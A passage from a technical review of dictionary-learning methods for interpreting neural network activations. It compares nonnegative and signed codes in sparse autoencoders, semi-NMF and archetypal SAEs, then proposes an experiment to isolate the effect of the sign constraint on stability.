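Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test may favour TopK because a zero in a nonnegative code clearly means that the concept is absent. In a signed code for "man" and "woman", zero could mean that neither is present or that the input lies halfway between them. This argument is about interpretation and holds even if signed codes are more stable.

Another argument is that nonnegative codes build each data point by adding parts. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, cite Lee and Seung's work on faces as a reason to use semi-NMF on language models. They factored neuron activations in the models' MLP layers, which process each token separately. They constrained the codes to be nonnegative and kept only the largest 1 percent of each atom's entries by absolute value (5 percent for GPT-2), so each atom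 represented a small group of neurons.

Semi-NMF with 100 atoms, fitted to 200 sentences, steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B towards a concept better than SAEs did. It detected concepts about as well as large public SAEs and better than SAEs with 100 units trained on the same sentences. But the SAEs it beat also have nonnegative codes, so the sign constraint can't explain the difference. Semi-NMF's sparse atoms and its fitting of codes directly, without an encoder, are more likely explanations. Shafran and colleagues also note that SAEs were hard to train on such a small data set.

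Lee and Seung's argument is weaker for semi-NMF because atoms with entries of either sign can cancel even when their weights are positive. For example, in one of the experiments on neuron groups in GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by all the weekday atoms made every weekday more likely as the next word. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day made that day more likely and most of the others less likely.

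Shafran and colleagues initialised semi-NMF in three ways and found similar scores for steering and detection. This shows that the method's performance doesn't depend much on the starting point. But two different dictionaries can perform equally well, so testing stability would require matching the atoms and codes from the different starts.

### Keeping the atoms near the data

Archetypal SAEs (Fel et al., 2025) restrict the atoms instead of the signs of the codes. Each atom must be a weighted average of cluster centres found by running k-means on the data. A relaxed version lets each atom move a limited distance from such an average.

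A restriction like this could in principle help identify atoms when combined with nonnegative codes. If every atom is an average of data points, the codes are nonnegative, and the fit is exact, then the atoms generate the same cone as the data. Each extreme ray of that cone must then contain an atom, as in the separable case. But if the data surround the origin, as mean-centered data usually do, the cone is the whole space and has no extreme rays.

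Fel and colleagues reported that archetypal SAEs were much more stable than ordinary ones. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to initialization. The k-means step gave the same centres each time, so every archetypal run started with the same dictionary, while the ordinary SAEs started from different random ones. The archetypal runs could therefore agree at the end without having converged.

To test this, Brzozowski and Chung gave each archetypal run its own random starting dictionary. They measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from each atom to the nearest atom in the other run. The archetypal constraint slowed convergence. On Pythia-160M, the average distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17.

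They also removed the constraint but kept the shared start, leaving an ordinary SAE that starts from the cluster centres. After one-to-one matching, its average distance on Pythia was 0.112, compared with 0.170 for the full archetypal SAE and 0.200 for an ordinary SAE with random starts. On DINOv2 the distances were 0.068, 0.243 and 0.433 respectively. In both cases, the shared start alone produced more agreement than the full archetypal SAE.

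The metric can also exaggerate stability. If the data lie far from the origin, all the cluster centres point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated centres have a high cosine similarity. On Pythia, the average cosine between two centres was 0.362 before subtracting the mean of the data and 0.002 afterwards. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of one language model and one class of images, with a single set of training settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

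### Isolating the sign constraint

A fair test of nonnegativity would start with artificial data with known atoms and signs. One data set would have nonnegative codes and the other signed codes. On the nonnegative data, the nonnegative and signed SAEs could both have as many units as there are true atoms. The signed SAE could then use negative codes even though the data doesn't require them, and any difference in recovery would show whether the constraint helps when it is correct.

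On the signed data, the nonnegative SAE would need twice as many units. A dictionary of N atoms with signed codes is equivalent to one of 2N atoms with nonnegative codes if the 2N atoms form exact antipodal pairs and the two atoms in a pair are never active together. Comparing N atoms with signed codes to 2N unrestricted atoms with nonnegative codes therefore matches capacity and changes only whether the atoms must form such pairs. The same comparison would work on real activations, where the true signs are unknown.

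The experimenter should give each run its own initial weights and data order, and centre the activations before computing any cosines. Dead units should be reported separately, and nonnegative atoms should be matched by signed cosine so that an atom can't be matched with its opposite. The experimenter should also score atoms and codes separately, using codes from both the trained encoder and a solver that obeys the same sign constraint. On the artificial data, comparing each dictionary with the true atoms would reveal runs that agree on the wrong answer.

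If 2N nonnegative atoms agreed across runs as well as N signed ones, limited capacity would probably explain the gap on Pythia. If they still agreed less, the gap would probably come from being free to place the two halves of each axis separately.
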